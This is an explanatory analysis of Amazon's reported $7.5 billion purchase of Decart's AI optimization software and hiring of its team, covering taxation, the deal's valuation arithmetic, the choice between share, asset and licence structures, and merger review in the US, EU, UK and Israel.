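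A dispute over Wiz will probably influence how Israel taxes Decart. Like Wiz, Decart has an American parent company and does most of its development through a subsidiary in Tel Aviv. Wiz argues that its technology belongs to an American company, while the Israel Tax Authority believes that most of it was developed in Israel and wants to tax it on that basis. Wiz and its founders have paid about NIS 8 billion so far. The authority is demanding another NIS 20 billion in total from the founders, and Globes' sources expect a compromise of NIS 12 billion to 13 billion. The question may matter even more for Decart because it is mainly selling technology.

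The two sides in the Wiz case also disagree about which day's exchange rate to use, because the dollar fell between the sale's announcement and its completion. Decart's founders could face that question several times if Amazon pays them in stages.

### How much faster do Amazon's chips have to run?

If Amazon spends *S* billion dollars a year on AI computing and uses Decart's technology for *n* years, it needs this gain in output to recover the price:

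required gain = 7.5 / (*S* × *n*)

At $100 billion of spending a year for five years, the required gain is 1.5%. Andy Jassy said in October that Amazon was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds, which is about 2.25 million a year. A 1.5% gain is like adding 34,000 chips a year.

Amazon expects capital investments of $220 billion in 2026, up from $128 billion in 2025. Using the 2026 figure, the required gain is only about 0.7%. But that figure includes robots and satellites, and even the AWS part includes many ordinary servers. On the other hand, 鲍 reports that Amazon spent $75.9 billion in the third quarter alone and expects a significant increase in 2027.

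| Yearly spending | What it represents | Gain needed over five years |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | A cautious assumption | 3.0% |
| $100 billion | The example above | 1.5% |
| $220 billion | All planned capital spending in 2026 | 0.7% |
| $304 billion | Third-quarter spending continued for a year | 0.5% |

These percentages are averages over all the computing, but Decart's software will run on only part of it because many AWS customers use their own software. If Amazon spends $100 billion a year but can use the technology on only a fifth of that computing, it needs a 7.5% gain on that fifth. That is still far below the speedups Decart advertises, though Amazon's own software is better than the baselines Decart probably used.

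The formula also ignores the time value of money. At a discount rate of 10%, five equal yearly gains are worth about 3.8 times one year's gain, so the required gain in the $100 billion example rises from 1.5% to 2%. Amazon will pay part of the price years from now, which partly offsets this increase. The formula makes the deal look worse than it is by leaving out the electricity that more efficient chips save.

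The formula's most serious weakness is that it attributes every improvement to the purchase, including those the existing partnership or Amazon's engineers would have produced anyway. If Decart's team achieves a 5% improvement and Amazon would have achieved 4% without the purchase, the purchase adds only 1 percentage point, which is too little to justify the price in the $100 billion example.

The team might also achieve the same improvements sooner. If Amazon spends $100 billion in a year, getting a 5% gain one year earlier is worth $5 billion, or two-thirds of the price. Decart's engineers would need to do this more than once to cover the price, for instance with each new Trainium generation.

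The price is reasonable if the team can stay a few percentage points ahead of what Amazon would have achieved without it. That seems achievable for the next year or two, especially on new chips, but less likely for all five years because AI agents have quickly improved at writing kernels. Amazon would be better protected against that risk if much of the price depended on the targets, rather than only the last $500 million or less.

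### Comparison with other Israeli exits

The Decart deal appears to be the fifth-largest sale of an Israeli technology company by reported price. The prices below for Wiz and CyberArk come from Chambers' *Corporate M and A 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers. Mobileye's comes from Ynetnews' *Google parent company to acquire Wiz for $32 billion*, Armis's from IsraelSeen and Classiq's from CTech, Calcalist's English edition. The years are when the companies announced the deals.

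| Company | Business | Buyer | Year | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiz | Cloud security | Google | 2025 | $32 billion |
| CyberArk | Identity security | Palo Alto Networks | 2025 | $25 billion |
| Mobileye | Driver assistance | Intel | 2017 | About $15 billion |
| Armis | Device security | ServiceNow | 2025 | $7.75 billion |
| Decart (technology and team) | AI optimization | Amazon | 2026 | About $7.5 billion |
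| Mellanox | Networking chips | Nvidia | 2019 | $6.9 billion |
| Classiq | Quantum software | Intel | 2026 | $2.3 billion |

The prices of Decart and Armis are close enough that a slightly higher final price could reverse their order. Mellanox cost more than Decart after adjusting for inflation, which has been more than 25% since 2019. If Decart's founders miss their targets or leave early, Amazon may pay less than Nvidia paid for Mellanox even without that adjustment.

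Amazon is also buying much less of a company than the other buyers did. Mellanox and CyberArk were public companies with large sales, and their buyers got the whole business, including its customers, cash and debts. Decart's shareholders will keep whatever Amazon doesn't buy, including the world models and possibly much of the $300 million raised in May. Their total proceeds could therefore exceed $7.5 billion, although the models may be worth little without the people who built them.

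Amazon is paying about $75 million for each of Decart's roughly 100 employees. Google paid about $18 million for each of Wiz's 1,800, and also got a large business selling security software. Decart's founders kept so much of their company that each could receive $1.5 billion or more. That is over half of what Wiz's founders each received, from a deal less than a quarter of the size. However, Decart's founders will have to wait to be paid, whereas Wiz's founders received cash when the sale closed.

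According to Chambers, deals to buy selected assets or hire a team became more common in Israel in 2025, as foreign companies looked for engineers without paying for whole businesses. Buyers also deferred payment more often. Decart's deal has all these features but is far larger than most of those deals.

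## Buying the technology and hiring the team instead of buying the company

Amazon could have bought all of Decart, as Anthropic apparently planned to. It could also have licensed the software and hired the founders, as it did with two other AI startups in 2024. Any of these deals would have brought the same engineers to Amazon, but the deals differ in who owns the software afterwards, who is liable for Decart's past mistakes, how investors get their money, and which authorities can object.

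### Shares, assets or a licence

In a share purchase, the buyer pays the shareholders, and the company continues under a new owner. It keeps its software, contracts, cash and staff, and also its liabilities. If someone sues over something the startup did years earlier, the buyer's new subsidiary has to defend the lawsuit. Buyers often hold back part of the price for a year or more to cover unexpected liabilities.

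In an asset purchase, the buyer chooses what it wants and pays the seller for it. The seller settles its debts and taxes, then distributes what is left to its shareholders. Old liabilities normally stay with the seller unless the buyer agrees to take them on, though American courts make exceptions, for example when the buyer is continuing the same business under another name. Transferring a customer contract may require the customer's consent, and the buyer has to offer a new job to each employee it wants to hire.

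With a non-exclusive licence, the startup still owns the software and can license it to the buyer's competitors. The buyer separately hires the people it wants. The licence fee goes to the startup, which can pass it on to investors. When Microsoft made such a deal with the AI startup Inflection in 2024, most of the money went to investors, according to Sherwood News. Some of them, including the venture firm Greylock, got back one and a half times their investment.

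| | Share purchase | Asset purchase | Non-exclusive licence and hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of the software | The startup, which now belongs to the buyer | The buyer | The startup, which still belongs to its investors and founders |
| Old liabilities | Stay in the startup, so the buyer bears the cost | Mostly stay with the seller | Stay with the startup |
| How investors are paid | Directly by the buyer | By the startup, after debts and taxes | By the startup, out of the licence fee |
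| US merger notification | Required above a set value | Required above a set value | Usually not required |

Staff who don't get an offer from the buyer do worst under a licence. They still hold shares in a company that has lost its leaders, and the company decides how much of the licence fee to pay out. In an asset purchase they may also lose their jobs, but the company has more to distribute because it sold its main asset at full price.

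### Why Amazon might want to own DOS

Amazon is buying assets from Decart and hiring its team under the same agreement. According to GeekRadar, Amazon confirmed to the technology site The Register that the purchase covers the optimization technology and personnel. This supports the account of Bloomberg's unnamed source, who said Decart's AI models were not included.

In Amazon's 2024 deals, the startups kept ownership of their technology. Amazon hired David Luan, chief executive of the AI agent startup Adept, along with some of his colleagues, and licensed part of Adept's technology. Two months later, it hired the founders and about a quarter of the staff of Covariant, which makes AI models for robots, and took a non-exclusive licence to those models.

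A licence to DOS would have been less useful to Amazon than ownership. Decart could have licensed the same software to Google or Nvidia. Amazon would also have needed permission for anything the licence did not allow, such as publishing Decart's kernels or supplying them to companies that buy Trainium for their own data centres. As the owner, Amazon can do these things, subject to any rights Decart has already granted.

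By not buying the whole company, Amazon also avoids paying for world models it doesn't seem to want, and probably avoids most legal claims over how Decart built them. For example, Decart trained Oasis, one of these models, on video of people playing Minecraft, and Decart would normally have to answer a copyright claim over that video.

It is unclear when the parties settled on this form. Calcalist reported late changes to the deal's legal structure, which may have been a switch from a share purchase, but neither company has said so.

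### How other AI companies arranged similar deals

The table compares the Decart deal with five earlier ones. The prices are mostly press estimates, and those for licence deals may include money for the people hired.

| Deal | Form | Reported price | Known regulatory outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection, March 2024 | Non-exclusive licence, most of the staff hired | $650 million | UK cleared it, EU dropped the case, US opened an inquiry |
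| Amazon and Adept, June 2024 | Licence, leaders and researchers hired | About $330 million | Informal US inquiry, no action announced |
| Amazon and Covariant, August 2024 | Non-exclusive licence, founders and some staff hired | About $400 million | No action announced |
| Google and Windsurf, July 2025 | Non-exclusive licence, chief executive and researchers hired | $2.4 billion | No action announced |
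| Nvidia and Groq, December 2025 | Non-exclusive licence, leaders and engineers hired | About $20 billion | Senators asked for scrutiny, no decision announced |
| Amazon and Decart, November 2026 | Software bought, founders and team hired | About $7.5 billion | Awaiting clearance |

Decart is the only one of the six startups that agreed to sell its main technology outright. Nvidia reportedly spent more than twice as much as Amazon to license Groq's technology and hire people from the company, so price does not explain why Decart sold.

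Amazon had good reason to avoid merger reviews in 2024. In January of that year it abandoned its purchase of iRobot, the maker of Roomba vacuum cleaners, because it saw no way to get the European Commission's approval. The Commission feared that Amazon would make it harder for rival manufacturers to sell vacuum cleaners on its online store. Amazon made the Adept deal five months later. It has now chosen to buy DOS and so accepted the kind of review that a non-exclusive licence would probably have avoided.

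### The US notification rules

Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, companies must notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department before they complete a purchase of shares or assets worth at least a set amount, which is $133.9 million in 2026. Some purchases involving smaller companies are exempt, up to a value of about $535 million.

Both sides normally have to wait 30 days after filing. If the agency reviewing the deal still has concerns, it can make a "second request" for documents and data. The companies then have to wait 30 days after supplying the material, which often takes months to gather. Companies that close too early risk a fine of more than $50,000 a day.

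Software and patents count as assets. The agencies generally also treat an exclusive licence as an asset purchase if it prevents even the owner from using the technology. A non-exclusive licence does not count, and neither does hiring people. A company can therefore obtain most of what makes a startup valuable without notifying the agencies. A rule prohibits arranging a deal to avoid notification, but the agencies would have to show that avoidance was the purpose.

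The reported price of the Decart deal, $7.5 billion, is far above the $133.9 million minimum. Part of that price may be pay for future work, but the software would be worth less than the minimum only if such pay made up more than 98% of the total.

The purchase might be exempt because the rules excuse purchases of assets located outside the United States, unless those assets produced more than the minimum value in US sales in the previous year. DOS probably earned much less than that minimum, which is $133.9 million. The exemption could depend on whether DOS belongs to Decart's American parent or to its subsidiary in Tel Aviv. Much the same question arose in the tax dispute over Wiz. Amazon has said only that the deal needs regulatory approval, without naming the authorities.

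The founders may also have to file. Someone who acquires more than $133.9 million of a company's shares can need clearance, and a person who helps run the company would find it hard to claim the exemption for passive investors. If Amazon paid each founder $1.5 billion, mostly in shares, each could pass the limit well before the five years were over.

Merger agreements often require the companies to file within about ten working days. For a deal signed on 23 November, that would mean filing on 8 December, and the first waiting period would end on 7 January 2027. The antitrust agencies can finish sooner, and a second request would probably delay completion until well into 2027.

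As of early December, no authority appears to have announced an inquiry into the Decart deal, and no filing appears to be public. US law keeps these filings confidential, so the companies may still have made one.

### What the FTC has done about acquihires

The FTC began asking about Amazon's use of such deals within weeks of the Adept deal. Reuters' *Exclusive-FTC seeking details on Amazon deal with AI startup Adept, source says* (2024) reported that the commission had asked Amazon for more information. The inquiry was informal, and such inquiries do not always lead to an investigation, according to BusinessWorld's *FTC seeking details on Amazon deal with AI startup Adept*, which carried the same Reuters report.

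Three senators had already urged the FTC and the Justice Department to investigate. Critics suspected that Amazon had in effect bought Adept while avoiding a merger review, according to Asia Business Daily's *US Competition Authorities Investigate Amazon-AI Startup Deal*. The FTC was also looking into Microsoft's deal with Inflection, partly to find out whether Microsoft had tried to avoid the disclosure rules, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon/Adept Deal Subject of FTC Inquiry*.

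Political pressure continued under the next administration. On 16 January 2026, Bloomberg published an interview with the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, and reported in the headline that the agency would review acquihires. Democratic senators Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal cited the interview in a letter to the two agencies, along with coverage of the Windsurf and Groq deals. The letter was about "reverse acqui-hires", in which a large company hires a startup's leaders and usually licenses its technology but leaves the startup in place.

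None of this seems to have led to a lawsuit or settlement over an acquihire. The Clayton Act prohibits any purchase of shares or assets that may substantially lessen competition, so the agencies can act even if the companies did not have to report the deal. But they would have to persuade a court that a non-exclusive licence and job offers amounted to a purchase of shares or assets. They would not have that difficulty with Decart, because Amazon is plainly buying an asset.

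### Europe and the UK

In September 2024, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided that it could review Microsoft's deal with Inflection as a merger, because Microsoft had acquired a team and its know-how as well as rights to Inflection's technology. The CMA then cleared the deal because it found that Inflection was not a strong enough competitor for its loss to matter much.

The European Commission also considered the deal a merger because the staff and the licence together transferred Inflection's position in the market to Microsoft. Inflection's sales were too small for the Commission to review the deal directly, so seven EU countries had asked it to take the case. They withdrew their requests after the EU's highest court ruled that the Commission could not accept merger cases from countries that lacked the power to review those mergers themselves. The Commission closed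 the case without judging the deal's effect on competition.

Decart almost certainly also falls below the EU's thresholds. A direct review requires at least two of the companies involved to have EU sales of more than €100 million each, and Decart's total sales were probably lower than that. But some EU countries can call in smaller deals and then refer them to the Commission, as Italy did when Nvidia bought Run:ai. The Commission approved that purchase without conditions in December 2024, partly because customers had other software to choose from.

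The UK has had a broader test since January 2025. The CMA can review a deal if one company has at least a third of a UK market and UK sales above £350 million, and the other has some connection with the country. In 2025 the CMA estimated Amazon's share of the UK cloud market at 30 to 40%, so Amazon may meet this test even if Decart sells very little there. Companies don't have to notify the CMA of a deal, but it can open a case itself.

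### Israeli competition and technology-transfer rules

Israeli competition law covers the purchase of most of a company's assets as well as the purchase of its shares. The companies have to notify the Israel Competition Authority if their sales in Israel are high enough or if the deal would give them more than half of a market. The authority then has 30 days to decide, and it can extend that period. Amazon has large sales in Israel, but Decart may not, since most of its known customers and partners are American. The purchase of DOS might therefore not require a filing, even if DOS accounts for most of Decart's value.

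A separate law applies if Decart developed any of its software with grants from the Israel Innovation Authority, a government agency. Companies need the agency's permission to transfer such technology abroad, and usually have to pay the agency. The payment can reach six times the grants plus interest, although the limit is lower if most of the research jobs stay in Israel. Even at the six-fold limit, a grant of NIS 5 million would lead to a payment of only about NIS 30 million ($9 million) before interest. Decart does not seem to have reported receiving any grants.

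The rule might not apply even to technology that had received a grant, because the rights would stay in Israel if an Israeli company within Annapurna Labs bought and kept them. Globes did not report which legal entity will own the software.

### Could the deal harm competition?

The most obvious concern is the loss of an independent supplier. A regulator would ask whether Amazon could hurt its competitors by withdrawing the software or letting their versions fall behind, and whether it would profit from doing so.

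Leaving aside the cost of supporting the software, withholding it pays if:

sales won from competitors × profit margin > licence income lost

In a hypothetical case, a competing cloud company pays Amazon $10 million a year to license DOS. If Amazon ends the licence and $100 million of the competitor's business moves to Amazon at a 30% margin, Amazon gains $30 million and loses the $10 million fee. If only $20 million moves, Amazon gains $6 million, so it would do better to keep the licence. Whether ending the licence makes Amazon money depends on how much customers would miss DOS.

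Other companies probably would not miss Decart's optimization software, DOS, much. Free programs such as vLLM are already fast on Nvidia's chips, and the biggest AI labs write many of their own kernels. Decart was also too small to have supplied more than a fraction of the market. A regulator would have a better case if it found a kind of chip or workload for which DOS had no good substitute. To look for one, it could get the licensees' names and measurements that Decart has never published.

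Chip makers have also bought or agreed to buy OctoAI and Modular. A regulator may therefore care less about DOS alone than about whether chip makers will soon own all the best software that runs on several makers' chips. Even then, the free programs would remain, and chip makers contribute to them because they need their own chips to work well with those programs.

Amazon and Decart also compete directly in one small area, since both sell access to open language models, Amazon through Bedrock and Decart through Cogito. Cogito offers so few models that losing it would hardly reduce customers' choice.

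Confidential information could be a more practical problem. While tuning customers' models, Decart's engineers may have learned how the models work, how many chips they need and what they cost to run. Some of those customers may compete with AWS or offer models that compete with Amazon's. Regulators often require the buyer to keep such information from staff who could use it.

### The case for the deal

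Amazon says the technology will help "more customers" train and run AI models faster and at lower cost. This could increase competition among AI chip makers. If Decart's engineers make Trainium 10% faster at the same price, customers pay about 9% less for the same work, and Nvidia has more reason to cut its prices. The benefit would reach more customers once Amazon sells Trainium outside its own cloud.

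A regulator could object that Amazon didn't need to buy DOS to get these benefits. Decart had been tuning software for Trainium since 2025 as an independent company, and Amazon could have paid it to do more. The objection is fair but not decisive, because an independent Decart would have had to divide its engineers among several chips and its own models, and Amazon might have hesitated to show an outside company its plans for future Trainium chips.

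Without the Amazon deal, Decart might also have sold to a different buyer. Nvidia had been in talks with Decart, and a purchase by Nvidia would have given the dominant chip maker control of software that helps its competitors. Amazon is a safer buyer in that respect. But Decart did not urgently need cash, so a regulator would not have to accept that it would have been sold anyway.

On the public evidence, authorities seem more likely to clear the deal than to block it. If they wanted conditions, the simplest would require Amazon to honour existing licences and protect licensees' information. A promise to keep DOS equally good on every chip would be much harder to enforce, because a regulator can't easily tell neglect from an engineering problem.

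### Lucy and Oasis after the deal

Decart will keep Lucy and Oasis, according to Deutscher. 虎嗅网 says Amazon is buying all of Decart's main products except Oasis. Deutscher's version is more likely to be right about Lucy, because it matches what Bloomberg's source said about the models in general.

Neither company seems to have said who will run Decart or whether it will keep developing the models. The founders can hardly run it themselves, since they have committed to Amazon for five years. Unless they give up their shares, they will still own most of Decart while working full-time for Amazon.

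Decart will also need Amazon's permission to keep using DOS if its models depend on it. Sellers in this position usually ask for a licence back, and Decart probably did too, but nobody has reported the terms. Without DOS, Lucy could become slower or more expensive to run, and Decart would have lost most of the engineers who could fix that.

eBay, the developers of self-driving cars who use Oasis 3 and the other customers therefore don't know how long they can rely on these products. Customers who reach Lucy through Bedrock are in the same position, because Amazon sells access to the model there but is not buying it. Decart does not appear to have announced any closures or changes.

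Decart could sell the models. Two months before the Decart deal, the chip maker AMD bought World Labs, a world-model company founded by the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li, for $8.2 billion, according to 虎嗅网. The Decart deal was about chip software, so the article seems to go too far in suggesting that Amazon's decision to leave Oasis behind is a bad sign for startups of this kind. The World Labs price is no guide to what Decart's models are worth, because a buyer would get little of the team that made them.

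Other startups left behind by such deals have had mixed results. Cognition, which makes AI coding tools, agreed to buy what remained of Windsurf within days of Google's deal. Groq kept its cloud service and appointed a new chief executive. Inflection shifted from its consumer chatbot to serving businesses. Decart is starting with less, because it is selling its most valuable software, while those companies kept their technology.

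### Staff and existing DOS customers

Amazon has not said whether it will hire all of Decart's researchers and engineers. About 100 employees will reportedly become millionaires, but that is because of their shares and doesn't mean Amazon has offered each of them a job. Some people would have to stay at Decart, at least for a while, to serve customers, collect payments and distribute the money.

Companies that already license DOS could keep using their current version on the agreed terms, because under US copyright law a written non-exclusive licence generally survives the sale of the software if the owner signed it before the sale. The law would not entitle them to new versions. To get updates and support, they would need a contract that promises them and a new owner that has taken over that promise.

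Cogito's position is less certain because neither Amazon's announcement nor the press coverage seems to mention it. It runs on DOS but is a service, not part of the optimization software. Amazon could absorb it into Bedrock, or Decart could continue it under a licence. Customers can switch providers fairly easily because other companies also offer the open models that Cogito serves.
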